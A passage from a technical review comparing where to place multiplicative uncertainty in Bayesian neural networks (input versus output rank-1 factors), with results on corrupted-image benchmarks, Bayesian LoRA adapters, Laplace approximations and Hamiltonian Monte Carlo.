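The variance from input factors depends on the size of the individual contributions a_j, while the variance from output factors depends on their sum, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. With both factors, the total variance is the sum of these two variances plus a small term, σ⁴Σa_j². The table shows the calculation for two units with σ = 0.1.

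| Contributions | Sum | Variance, input only | Variance, output only | Variance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3, −3, 2, −1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

In the first unit, all the contributions have the same sign, and the output factor gives four times as much variance as the input factors. In the second, large contributions nearly cancel, and the input factors give 23 times as much variance as the output factor. Using both kinds of factor gives the two units nearly the same variance. An edge detector on a smooth patch of sky is like the second unit because it subtracts neighbouring values that are almost equal. (In a convolutional layer, each a_j is the total contribution of one input channel.)

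The two kinds of noise also differ in how they affect several units together. All output units read the same s_j, so a low draw weakens input j for every one of them. The covariance between units i and k is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_k) = \sigma^2 \sum_j W_{ij} W_{kj} x_j^2$$

where h_i is the value of unit i before the activation function. Output factors are drawn separately for each unit, so this covariance is zero. The effective weights show the same contrast. With input factors alone, all positive weights in a column rise and fall in perfect step, and with output factors alone, all positive weights in a row do.

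Independent noise on every weight gives a third pattern. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) uses noise proportional to each weight and derives the variance αΣ(θ_ij x_i)² for a linear layer, where θ_ij is a weight and α is the relative variance. This equals the variance from input factors when α = σ², but each unit gets its own draw instead of sharing the noise.

Input factors can also switch a ReLU unit on or off by changing the sign of its value, which a positive output factor cannot do. For the unit with contributions 3, −3, 2 and −1, normal input factors with σ = 0.3 push the value below zero in 24% of draws, compared with about 0.04% for an output factor with the same σ. Real corruptions also switch units on and off, which might seem a good reason to prefer input factors.

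### How one layer's output factor becomes the next layer's input factor

That reason loses most of its force once the layers are stacked. For any positive r,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r\,h) = r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$$

For a positive factor r, ReLU(rh) = r ReLU(h). If h is 2 and r is 1.2, both sides are 2.4, and if h is −1, both are zero. Scaling a unit before a ReLU is therefore the same as scaling it afterwards, which is what the next layer's input factor does. This still holds with max or average pooling between the layers, because scaling a whole channel by a positive factor before pooling gives the same result as scaling it afterwards.

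Consider a plain network with L layers, no normalisation and no skip connections. An input-only version has factors s¹ to sᴸ, and an output-only version has r¹ to rᴸ. The factors r¹ to rᴸ⁻¹ can all move forward and take the place of s² to sᴸ. Two differences remain:

- The input-only network has noise on the image itself, through s¹.
- The output-only network has noise on the class scores, through rᴸ.

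A draw of s¹ resembles a shift in colour or contrast, but not blur or grain. If the small advantage that Trinh and colleagues report for output factors is real, in a plain network it would have to come from the two ends of the network.

Real networks depart from this in several ways.

The exchange fails if the factor r is negative. When r is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, this almost never happens at σ = 0.1, but it happens in about 5% of draws at σ = 0.6, which a strong entropy reward can produce. On CIFAR-10, Dusenberry and colleagues drew the initial means of their factors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 2% of the means started negative. Negative values don't seem essential on corrupted images. When the group compared normal factors with log-normal ones, which are always positive, the NLL on CIFAR-10-C was about the same, though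 the normal factors had better NLL and ECE on clean images.

The exchange still holds if r multiplies both the weighted sum and the bias, as in Trinh and colleagues' layers. It fails if the layer adds the bias after multiplying by r. For example, with a weighted sum of 2, a bias of −1.5 and r = 0.7, scaling both gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but scaling only the sum gives 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

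A batch normalisation layer between the output factor and the ReLU turns part of the factor's multiplicative noise into additive noise. Suppose a channel's values have mean 10 and standard deviation 1 across the batch, and σ = 0.1. A draw of 1.1 moves a value of 10 to 11, which is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean after normalisation. Without the draw, the normalised value would have been zero, and an input factor in the next layer would have left it at zero.

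In a residual network, a skip connection adds a copy of an earlier value to a layer's output. If that copy is 2 and the layer computes 1, an output factor of 1.2 scales only the 1, so the total changes from 3 to 3.2. An input factor of 1.2 on the next layer scales the whole total to 3.6, but only for that layer. The skip connection around that layer carries the original 3 forward.

Input and output factors are different models in Wide ResNet 28-10 because it has both normalisation and skip connections. VGG16 has no skip connections and is closer to a plain network. This difference could explain why placement mattered more in the first study. But Trinh and colleagues found much the same pattern in VGG16 as in ResNet18 and PreActResNet18, which also have skip connections and normalisation. Architecture is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

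### Two factors also mean more noise

A network with both factors differs from a one-sided network in the amount of noise as well as its position. If r and s are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, their product has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(r s) = (1+\sigma^2)^2 - 1 = 2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$$

At σ = 0.1, the product of both factors has a variance of 0.0201, compared with 0.01 for a single factor. Comparing "both" with "one" at the same σ therefore also compares two noise levels, with about twice the variance for "both". To get a product variance of 0.01, each factor needs a standard deviation of about 0.071.

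Using both factors also makes the prior looser. Suppose training strengthens one channel by 20%. Under a prior with standard deviation 0.1, a single factor with mean 1.2 has a KL penalty of 0.2²/(2 × 0.01) = 2.0. Two factors can share the change, with a mean of about 1.095 each, for a total penalty of 0.9. Matching the variance by narrowing both priors to a standard deviation of 0.071 raises the total to 1.8, which removes most of this second difference too.

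Matching the product does not make the noise identical in every unit. For the two units in the table above, input and output factors at 0.071 together give variances of 0.10 and 0.12. Input factors alone give 0.04 and 0.23, and an output factor alone gives 0.16 and 0.01. Using both spreads the noise more evenly across the units, which extra noise on one side cannot reproduce within a layer.

### Whether extra noise reconciles the studies

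Up to a point, more noise on the factors tends to help on corrupted images, even where it makes little difference on clean ones. A network with both factors could therefore do better on CIFAR-10-C simply because it is noisier. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared when Trinh and colleagues tuned γ, which controls the amount of noise, for each setting.

Their best values of γ support the same conclusion. The network with both factors did best at a lower γ than either one-sided network, which they attribute to the entropy of the product rising quickly when both factors widen. For a rough calculation, suppose the data don't constrain the factors, so each has a standard deviation of 0.3√(γ+1) under their VGG16 prior. Two factors at γ = 0 then have the same product variance as one factor at γ = 1.1, and two factors at γ = 3 match one factor at γ = 8.4, so comparing the settings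 at a single γ would have been misleading.

Dusenberry and colleagues tuned the prior too, which counts against this explanation. But the tuning may have been too coarse to remove the difference. In their main experiments they tried prior standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 1. If they used the same values here, the possible noise levels were:

| Prior standard deviation | Variance with one factor | Variance of the product with two |
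|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0201 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

A one-sided network could not have had a prior variance of 0.02, because the next value above 0.01 was 1. Training changes these variances, so the fitted noise levels may have been closer together or further apart than the prior variances.

The group's default of averaging predictions over only four draws probably hurt the network with both factors most, because its individual predictions are noisier. Its advantage on CIFAR-10-C is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of too few draws.

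The extra noise is the simplest explanation for the disagreement, but it is unproven, and the studies also differ in dataset, network, noise level and treatment of the unused factor. It also doesn't explain why input factors did slightly worse than output factors in the second study, since those two settings have the same number of noisy factors between layers. When tuning is limited, the noise level is probably worth tuning before the placement. Saving parameters is little reason to choose only one set of factors, because even using both adds only a few percent to the parameter count of most layers.

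### Designs that put uncertainty on one side only

Some recent methods for adapting large pretrained models are one-sided by design. Most build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it, BA. The matrix A reduces the layer's inputs to a few numbers, often eight, and B expands these into a correction to the layer's outputs.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) puts independent normal distributions on the entries of A and keeps B as a point estimate. The main reason is specific to LoRA, where B starts at zero so that the adapted model initially behaves like the pretrained one. While B is exactly zero, noise in A has no effect, but if B were noisy too, the correction would fluctuate from the first step. Leaving B without a distribution also halves the extra memory. Rank-1 factors start near 1 on both sides and their noise can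 start near zero, so the argument about starting values doesn't apply to them.

Training with noise on both matrices failed on all six question-answering datasets when A and B had the same settings. Dividing the matrix that sets B's standard deviations by 100 fixed this. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, averaged over three runs with ten draws each.

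| Dataset | NLL, A only | NLL, A and B | Accuracy, A only (%) | Accuracy, A and B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | **0.63** | 0.80 | 69.1 | **69.8** |
| ARC-Challenge | **0.78** | 0.91 | 68.8 | **70.3** |
| ARC-Easy | **0.40** | 0.46 | 85.6 | **86.3** |
| WinoGrande, medium | **0.54** | 0.55 | 73.7 | **74.9** |
| OpenBookQA | **0.50** | 0.51 | **81.5** | 81.3 |
| BoolQ | **0.31** | 0.32 | **87.0** | 86.5 |

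Noise on A alone gave a lower NLL than noise on both A and B on all six datasets, but noise on both gave higher accuracy on four of them. All of these tests used data similar to the training data. No test put noise on B alone, and when both had noise, B had so much less than A that the result is weak evidence of how equal noise on both would perform.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues did test under distribution shift. They trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on other science questions. The two ARC sets are fairly similar to the training data, while the university-level chemistry and physics questions differ from it much more. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

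| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 0.86 | 0.69 | **1.28** | 1.39 |
| Laplace approximation, fitted after training | **0.81** | 0.70 | 1.35 | **1.36** |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 0.83 | **0.60** | 1.38 | 1.46 |

One-sided noise was clearly better than none under both kinds of shift, but on the harder questions it no longer outperformed the other uncertainty methods. Much of the benefit came without noise at test time. On ARC-Challenge, using only the mean of A lowered the NLL from 1.16 to 0.89, and sampling lowered it by another 0.06. This resembles the result for image classifiers that keep some robustness from noisy training alone. However, the experiment did not include noise on both matrices, so it gives no evidence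 about where to place the noise under shift. Its changes in subject and difficulty are also very different from image corruptions such as fog or blur.

Later adapters have not filled this gap. Coscia and colleagues also put the noise on A, but scale it by the size of each weight and use a small network to adjust it for each input. Compared with ordinary LoRA at the same dropout rate, their method raised accuracy on commonsense questions by a relative 3% or so on average for Llama-2-7B and about 5% for Llama-3-8B. They also tested it on image classification and the properties of porous materials. They compared it only with other adaptation methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of which factor carries the noise.

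*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) instead places the uncertainty in the small space between A and B. With a similar number of parameters, its method was more accurate than BLoB on almost all tasks, but BLoB had better NLL and ECE. The two methods also differ in how they are trained and in whether they prune the adapter, so the position of the uncertainty is only one possible cause of these results. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests "adapter placement" by varying which parts of the model receive adapters, such as the attention layers, but does not compare the input and output sides of a layer.

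The clearest evidence that one particular factor can matter comes from tabular data. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) tested BatchEnsemble versions of simple fully connected networks, with 32 members and fixed factors, on 46 datasets. The full version gives each member its own input factors, output factors and biases in every layer. Removing only the first layer's input factor made the results worse, while keeping only that factor gave slightly better results than the full version.

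Gorishniy and colleagues explain that this factor gives each member a different version of the data before the first layer mixes the features. They then restored the other factors but started them all at 1, so that only the first factor started with random values, and this version did best. The extra factors therefore helped once they no longer added random differences at the start.

In the plain-network argument above, the first input factor is one of the two that cannot be exchanged for another, so such an effect could plausibly arise there. The effect may not transfer to photographs, because the tables have an average of 108 features, each with its own meaning, whereas a colour image gives the first layer only three channels to scale. Trinh and colleagues' output-only networks had no first input factor and did slightly better than the input-only ones on corrupted images.

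Nine of the 46 datasets have training and test sets that differ in a realistic way, for example because the test data are more recent. TabM did well on these compared with other neural networks, but the reported results of removing factors combine all 46 datasets, so they don't show whether the first input factor becomes more or less important when the training and test data differ in this way.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

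An experiment to settle the question would independently vary the amount of noise, the number of factors and the two ends of the network. Six versions are enough for a plain ReLU network. The numbers are standard deviations.

| Version | Factors between layers | First layer's input factor | Last layer's output factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | One, 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| Output only | One, 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
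| Both, unmatched | Two, 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both, matched | Two, 0.071 each | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One factor, both ends | One, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One factor, neither end | One, 0.1 | None | None |

In the matched version, the first layer's input factor and the last layer's output factor stay at 0.1 because no second factor acts at the same point. If the amount of noise explains the result of Dusenberry and colleagues, the unmatched version should beat the matched one, and the matched one should do about as well as "one factor, both ends". If having two factors helps in itself, the matched version should still beat "one factor, both ends". The four versions with one factor between layers cover every combination of the two ends, so comparing them shows what each end contributes.

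By the exchange argument, the matched version and "one factor, both ends" should differ very little in a plain network, so comparing them there is a useful check on the code. A residual network with normalisation is the more informative test. Input and output factors are no longer equivalent in that network, so the single factor between layers has to be tried as each.

The standard deviations should be fixed in a first round, because training would otherwise move the versions to different noise levels and they would no longer be matched. In a second round, the standard deviations can be learned, as in normal use, and the fitted values reported with the measured variance in each layer. In both rounds, each version needs its own sweep of the noise level, for example at a half, one, two and four times the values in the table. Publishing the full curves would show whether one placement performs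 better at its best noise level or only reaches its best performance at a lower level.

The usual precautions on tuning, draws and augmentation also apply here. The unused factor should be treated the same way in every version, either left out or kept as a point estimate. Scores should be reported separately for each type of corruption, since noise on the colour channels could plausibly help with contrast but not with blur.

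Three runs per version would not be enough. If accuracy on corrupted images varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, we could reliably detect only differences of more than about one point with three runs, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 16 runs per version. That is feasible with a small network on CIFAR-10, and a placement effect that needs more runs is probably too small to guide a design.

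## How factor uncertainty compares with single networks, ensembles and other Bayesian methods

Whether the uncertainty is on the input factors, the output factors or both makes only a small difference, so the larger practical question is whether to use uncertain factors at all. In 2020, Dusenberry and colleagues compared networks with uncertain input and output factors against a single network, BatchEnsemble, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a full variational posterior, which puts an independent normal distribution on every weight.

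### The 2020 results

The networks were Wide ResNet 28-10 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All rank-1 networks had four mixture components. Each score is an average over ten runs, and the scores on corrupted images are also averaged over 15 corruption types and five severities. Bold marks the best value for each dataset.

| Images | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean NLL | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
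|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 96.0 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 76.1 | 1.05 | 0.153 |
| | BatchEnsemble | 96.2 | 0.143 | 0.020 | 77.5 | 1.02 | 0.129 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 95.9 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 68.8 | 1.27 | 0.166 |
| | Full variational posterior | 94.7 | 0.214 | 0.029 | 71.3 | 1.46 | 0.181 |
| | Gaussian factors | 96.3 | 0.128 | **0.008** | 76.7 | 0.84 | **0.080** |
| | Cauchy factors | 96.5 | 0.120 | 0.009 | **80.5** | **0.74** | 0.090 |
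| | Deep ensemble, equal size | 96.3 | 0.115 | **0.008** | 77.2 | 0.84 | 0.089 |
| | Deep ensemble, larger | **96.6** | **0.114** | 0.010 | 77.9 | 0.81 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 79.8 | 0.875 | 0.085 | 51.3 | 2.70 | 0.239 |
| | BatchEnsemble | 81.5 | 0.734 | 0.033 | 54.1 | 2.49 | 0.191 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 79.6 | – | 0.050 | 51.5 | 2.33 | 0.148 |
| | Full variational posterior | 77.3 | 1.030 | 0.111 | 48.0 | 3.48 | 0.299 |
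| | Gaussian factors | 81.3 | 0.692 | 0.018 | 53.8 | 2.24 | 0.117 |
| | Cauchy factors | 82.4 | 0.689 | **0.012** | **57.8** | **2.04** | 0.142 |
| | Deep ensemble, equal size | 81.5 | 0.694 | 0.017 | 53.7 | 2.19 | **0.111** |
| | Deep ensemble, larger | **82.7** | **0.666** | 0.021 | 54.1 | 2.27 | 0.138 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 76.1 | 0.943 | 0.039 | 40.5 | 3.20 | 0.105 |
| | BatchEnsemble | 76.5 | 0.951 | 0.053 | 41.4 | 3.23 | 0.120 |
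| | Gaussian factors | 77.3 | 0.886 | **0.017** | **42.9** | **2.95** | 0.054 |
| | Cauchy factors | 77.2 | 0.897 | 0.019 | 42.5 | 2.98 | 0.059 |
| | Deep ensemble, larger | **77.5** | **0.877** | 0.031 | 42.1 | 2.98 | **0.050** |

On the CIFAR datasets, the larger ensemble has four full-width networks. The equal-size ensemble has four half-width networks, which together have about as many parameters as one full-width network.

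The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text reports an accuracy gain of 3.7 percentage points over BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10-C, but the table shows a gain of 3.0 points for Cauchy factors and a loss of 0.8 for Gaussian ones. In the same sentence, the NLL gain is for the Cauchy network, while the ECE gain matches the Gaussian one. The text also states that rank-1 networks beat equal-size ensembles on every CIFAR-100 score, but Gaussian factors are about level with those ensembles, and Cauchy factors have a worse ECE on corrupted images.

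The full variational posterior did worse than the single network on every score, although it has twice as many parameters. Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that noisy weights made training difficult and that priors on all the weights regularised the network too strongly. A fuller posterior can also fail for reasons other than poor optimisation, and the next section covers results from sampling the posterior almost exactly.

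These results come from the networks and training recipes of 2020, and changing the recipe can matter as much as adding the factors. For example, Dusenberry and colleagues quote results from the original paper on SWAG, a method that fits a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through near its end. In that paper, a plain Wide ResNet reached 96.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.129 on clean CIFAR-10, about the same as the Gaussian factors in the table. The factors also help much less than data augmentation on corrupted ImageNet images. Gaussian factors raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas AugMix lowered its error by almost nine points in the experiments of Mintun and colleagues.

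### Where the gains come from

Cauchy factors improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 4.4 points over the single network. Together with the earlier results for different numbers of draws, the table makes it possible to divide this gain into steps:

| Change | Accuracy (points) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network to BatchEnsemble | +1.4 | −0.03 | −0.024 |
| BatchEnsemble to Gaussian factors, one draw per component | −0.8 | −0.18 | −0.049 |
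| One draw to four draws per component | +0.6 | −0.04 | −0.006 |
| Gaussian to Cauchy factors, four draws each | +3.2 | −0.06 | +0.016 |

Having several members improved accuracy a little. Adding a normal distribution around each member greatly improved NLL and ECE but not accuracy. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy fell from 54.1% to 53.8% and ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.117. On ImageNet-C, adding the distributions also improved accuracy, by 1.5 points.

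Most of the gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C came from the heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution. The gap between the Gaussian and Cauchy rows of the main table slightly overstates this effect, because the Cauchy network used four draws per component and the Gaussian network used only one. But even with 25 draws, Gaussian factors reached only 77.8%, compared with 80.5% for the Cauchy network.

Longer training may also account for part of the gain. The rank-1 networks trained for 250 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 135 on ImageNet, compared with 200 and 90 for the single network. The tables don't include a single network trained on the longer schedule, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain if both trained for the same number of epochs.

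Extra draws made little difference on clean images, where even 25 draws per component lowered the Gaussian network's NLL only from 0.128 to 0.125. This is probably because different draws nearly always agree on a clean image. On a corrupted image, the top two classes are often close, so which one scores higher in a single draw can be a matter of chance.

These draws take a lot of computation at test time. One draw from each of four components requires four evaluations of the full-width network per image, as many as BatchEnsemble or the larger ensemble. The Cauchy results took 16 evaluations, and 25 draws per component take 100. The equal-size ensemble is equal in memory only. It needs about as much arithmetic as one full-width evaluation, because a half-width network does roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. With one draw per component, Gaussian factors roughly match this small ensemble on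 corrupted CIFAR images but take about four times as much computation at test time. They are a better choice than the larger ensemble when memory is the main constraint, since they store about a quarter as many parameters.

### Why Cauchy factors helped some networks and not others

Cauchy factors clearly helped the Wide ResNets, but on ImageNet they did slightly worse than Gaussian factors on every metric. This was despite the Cauchy network's advantage of again having four draws per component, compared with one for the Gaussian network.

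The third test used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict deaths from the hospital records in MIMIC-III. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived, and higher is better. A deep ensemble scored best, at 0.396. Gaussian factors scored 0.391, about the same as an ordinary network's 0.390. Cauchy factors scored 0.383, but their NLL was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, at 0.211 against 0.213.

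Dusenberry and colleagues suggest that heavy tails make training unstable in deep or recurrent networks. About 6% of draws from a Cauchy distribution with a centre of 1 and a width of 0.1 fall below 0 or above 2, and each layer has hundreds of factors. The effect of an extreme factor can grow through later layers. A recurrent network may run for hundreds of steps, and the same factor of 1.05 applied at each of 200 steps would multiply to about 17,000, although the network's gates would limit the effect.

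The settings they chose for each task are consistent with this explanation:

| Task | Gaussian prior, standard deviation | Cauchy prior, width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Hospital records | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The two tasks on which Cauchy factors gave disappointing results have the narrowest Cauchy priors, which is consistent with wider priors having made training fail. This evidence is indirect, because the widths after training may differ from the prior widths. The two recurrent networks also differed in batch size, learning rate and prior mean, so their tails are not the only possible cause of the gap.

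A direct test would be to train the same kind of network at several depths and record how often training diverges or the loss jumps. Dusenberry and colleagues also propose combining a heavy-tailed prior with a lighter-tailed posterior. This would still let some factors move far from 1 during training but remove the extreme draws. If instability is the problem, the combination should help ResNet-50 and the recurrent network most.

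### Do members that share weights differ enough?

Averaging several predictions helps only if they sometimes differ. Dusenberry and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of test images on which two members predict different classes, averaged over all pairs, and divided it by the error rate:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\text{share of images on which two members disagree}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

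Disagreement is divided by the error rate because less accurate members make more mistakes and so disagree more often. Two members with 96% accuracy that disagree on 2% of images score 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. Identical members score 0, and members with independent errors would score just under 2.

The rank-1 networks had more diverse members than BatchEnsemble on both CIFAR datasets, with the same or better accuracy. Dusenberry and colleagues attribute this diversity to the spread around each component. Without that spread, training can place several members in the same low-loss region, where they make nearly identical predictions.

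However, if each member's prediction uses a fresh random draw, the higher diversity could come from noise within the components, even if their means are the same. Two draws from a single component will also disagree on some images. Comparing the disagreement within a component to the disagreement between components would show how much of the diversity comes from this noise.

Evidence on whether BatchEnsemble's members differ from one another is mixed. In Zamyatin and colleagues' small MNIST network, the members almost never disagreed. On corrupted ImageNet images, BatchEnsemble's calibration was also closer to the single network's than to the deep ensemble's, with an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.105 for the single network and 0.050 for the deep ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, BatchEnsemble was 2.8 points more accurate than the single network, a gain as large as that of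 the larger deep ensemble. Averaging nearly identical members could hardly produce that gain, though training with several sets of factors might have improved the shared weights.

### The 2022 benchmark

Trinh and colleagues compared their node-based networks with three other methods:

- **SWAG** draws its weights from the normal distribution described above.
- **cSG-HMC** repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and collects samples of the weights along the way.
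- **ASAM** trains a single network to tolerate a worst-case change to its weights.

The node-based networks had four components, with uncertainty only on the output factors, and their training included the entropy reward. All methods except ASAM averaged 30 draws at test time. Each result is an average over 25 runs. The researchers also tested ensembles of five networks for every method.

| Network and images | Result |
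|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | SWAG best, node-based network competitive |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Node-based network best on NLL and error |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Node-based network best on NLL and ECE under corruption, with similar accuracy |
| PreActResNet18, TinyImageNet | Node-based network best on all three scores under corruption |

The scores appear only in plots, so the size of each advantage is hard to judge. On CIFAR-100, the node-based networks had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than the other methods on clean images, but their ECE stayed fairly low as the corruption became more severe, while that of the others rose quickly. One would expect this from a network trained to be less confident than it should be on clean images.

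Using four draws for every training image also made the node-based networks slow to train:

| Network and images | Node-based (hours) | SWAG (hours) | ASAM (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| PreActResNet18, TinyImageNet | 15.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

Training one node-based network takes about four times as long as training one SWAG network, so a comparison at equal training time would be between a single node-based network and an ensemble of about four SWAG networks. However, SWAG has to store many numbers for every weight.

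The benchmark includes neither BatchEnsemble nor Cauchy factors, so it can't show whether rewarding entropy in Gaussian factors works as well as giving the factors heavy tails. Both are ways to obtain larger disturbances during training.

### Low-rank weight matrices with a full posterior

A more recent method changes the weight matrix itself. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace it with a product of two thin matrices:

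$$W = AB^\top$$

For a layer with m outputs and n inputs, A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have k columns. Every entry of A and B has its own normal distribution, so no part of W is a point estimate. With k = 16, a 512 × 512 layer needs 32,768 parameters, while the same layer with rank-1 factors needs about 264,000. However, W is less flexible because its rank is at most 16, whereas a rank-1 network rescales a full weight matrix and keeps its capacity.

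The posterior is called "singular" because all of its probability lies on matrices of rank k or less, which have zero volume in the space of all matrices, like a sheet of paper in a room. Rank-1 factors also give a singular posterior when W is a point estimate, because the matrices they can produce depend on only m + n random numbers and so have zero volume too. Singularity therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods in that case, although Toure and Stephens present it as a difference and list rank-1 factors as covering the full space.

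Toure and Stephens tested whether the networks become more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network trained on adult intensive-care patients should be less certain about newborns. The detection score in the table is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Score | Low-rank matrices | Rank-1 factors | Deep ensemble of five |
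|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | NLL | 0.433 | 0.317 | **0.300** |
| | Detection of newborns | **0.802** | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | NLL | 0.527 | 0.507 | **0.434** |
| | Detection of news articles | 0.640 | 0.613 | **0.657** |
| Air pollution in Beijing | Mean absolute error | 10.63 | 10.80 | **10.45** |
| | Detection of data from Guangzhou | 0.710 | 0.580 | **0.730** |

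Low-rank matrices detected unfamiliar inputs better than rank-1 factors on all three tasks, but had a worse NLL on both classification tasks. On film reviews, the difference in detection was about as large as the variation between runs. The clearest advantage was on air pollution, where the 95% intervals from low-rank matrices contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 45% for rank-1 factors and 31% for the ensemble.

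None of these experiments used corrupted images, and a method could be very good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but no better than an ordinary network on foggy images. The study's two image tests used clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so they don't measure robustness to corruption either. On Fashion-MNIST, rank-1 factors were slightly more accurate than low-rank matrices (89.1% against 88.7%) but had a much worse ECE (0.079 against 0.011).

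The rank-1 baseline was also simpler than the 2020 networks. Toure and Stephens describe it with plain Gaussian factors and mention neither mixture components nor Cauchy tails. On the film reviews, combining five of their own low-rank networks into an ensemble lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.054 and raised the detection score from 0.64 to 0.73, although the ensemble result comes from a single run. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of components.

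### A Laplace approximation in a few hundred directions

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty after training by placing a normal distribution around the MAP solution. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply. Its full covariance matrix is too large to store, so *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (Faller and Martin, 2026) keeps only a few directions in the space of weights.

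They choose these directions by their effect on predictions. If Ψ is the covariance of the weights and J contains the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, the covariance of the outputs is approximately

$$\Sigma = J\,\Psi\,J^\top$$

Faller and Martin prove that the best subspace of a given size reproduces the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues, which are the combinations of outputs that vary most. Because the exact Ψ is usually impractical to compute, the practical version starts from a simpler estimate and computes the eigenvectors from 100 training images.

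The experiment used a ResNet9 with 668,234 parameters, trained on clean CIFAR-10, and kept 200 directions. The table compares the result with the MAP solution and the best method that picks 200 individual weights instead.

| Corruption | NLL, MAP | NLL, best 200 weights | NLL, 200 directions | ECE, MAP | ECE, 200 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.344 | 0.340 | **0.313** | 0.046 | **0.035** |
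| Elastic transformation | 0.527 | 0.522 | **0.490** | 0.065 | **0.050** |
| Gaussian blur | 0.354 | 0.352 | **0.341** | 0.032 | **0.022** |
| Impulse noise | 1.861 | 1.831 | **1.660** | 0.233 | **0.203** |

Choosing good directions mattered far more than simply having 200 uncertain numbers, since uncertainty on individual weights changed almost nothing. Even 450 individual weights gave an NLL of 0.288 at best on clean Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.248 for 120 directions. This supports the idea behind rank-1 factors, that a few random quantities can be enough if each one usefully affects many weights.

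The improvement on impulse noise is the largest in NLL, but an ECE of 0.203 still means severe overconfidence. The method works mainly by reducing confidence. It divides each class's score by

$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\Sigma_{ii}}$$

where Σ_ii is the variance of that score. With two classes, scores of 3 and 0 and a variance of 4 for each, the probability of the first class falls from 95% to 87%. When the variances are equal, the order of the classes cannot change, and neither can the accuracy. Faller and Martin report no accuracy on the corrupted images.

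Because the method leaves the weights unchanged, it also provides none of the protection that comes from training under noise. It needs no retraining, but storing 200 directions takes about 134 million numbers, 200 times as many as the network has. Rank-1 factors usually add a few percent. Faller and Martin did not test against rank-1 factors, and their network is much smaller than a Wide ResNet 28-10, so their scores can't be compared with those from 2020.

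## When a fuller posterior makes corrupted inputs worse

The full variational posterior did worse than a single network in the 2020 comparison, but poor optimisation could explain that. Results from sampling are harder to explain this way, because sampling does not force the posterior into a simpler shape. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, almost exactly. On clean CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network was more accurate than the MAP solution by over five percentage points. On images with the most severe pixelation, it was 44% accurate, while the MAP solution was 69% accurate.

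### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape, where low ground means high posterior density. Each sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its path in many small steps, using the gradient of the log-posterior over the whole training set.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. Otherwise, keep the old position.

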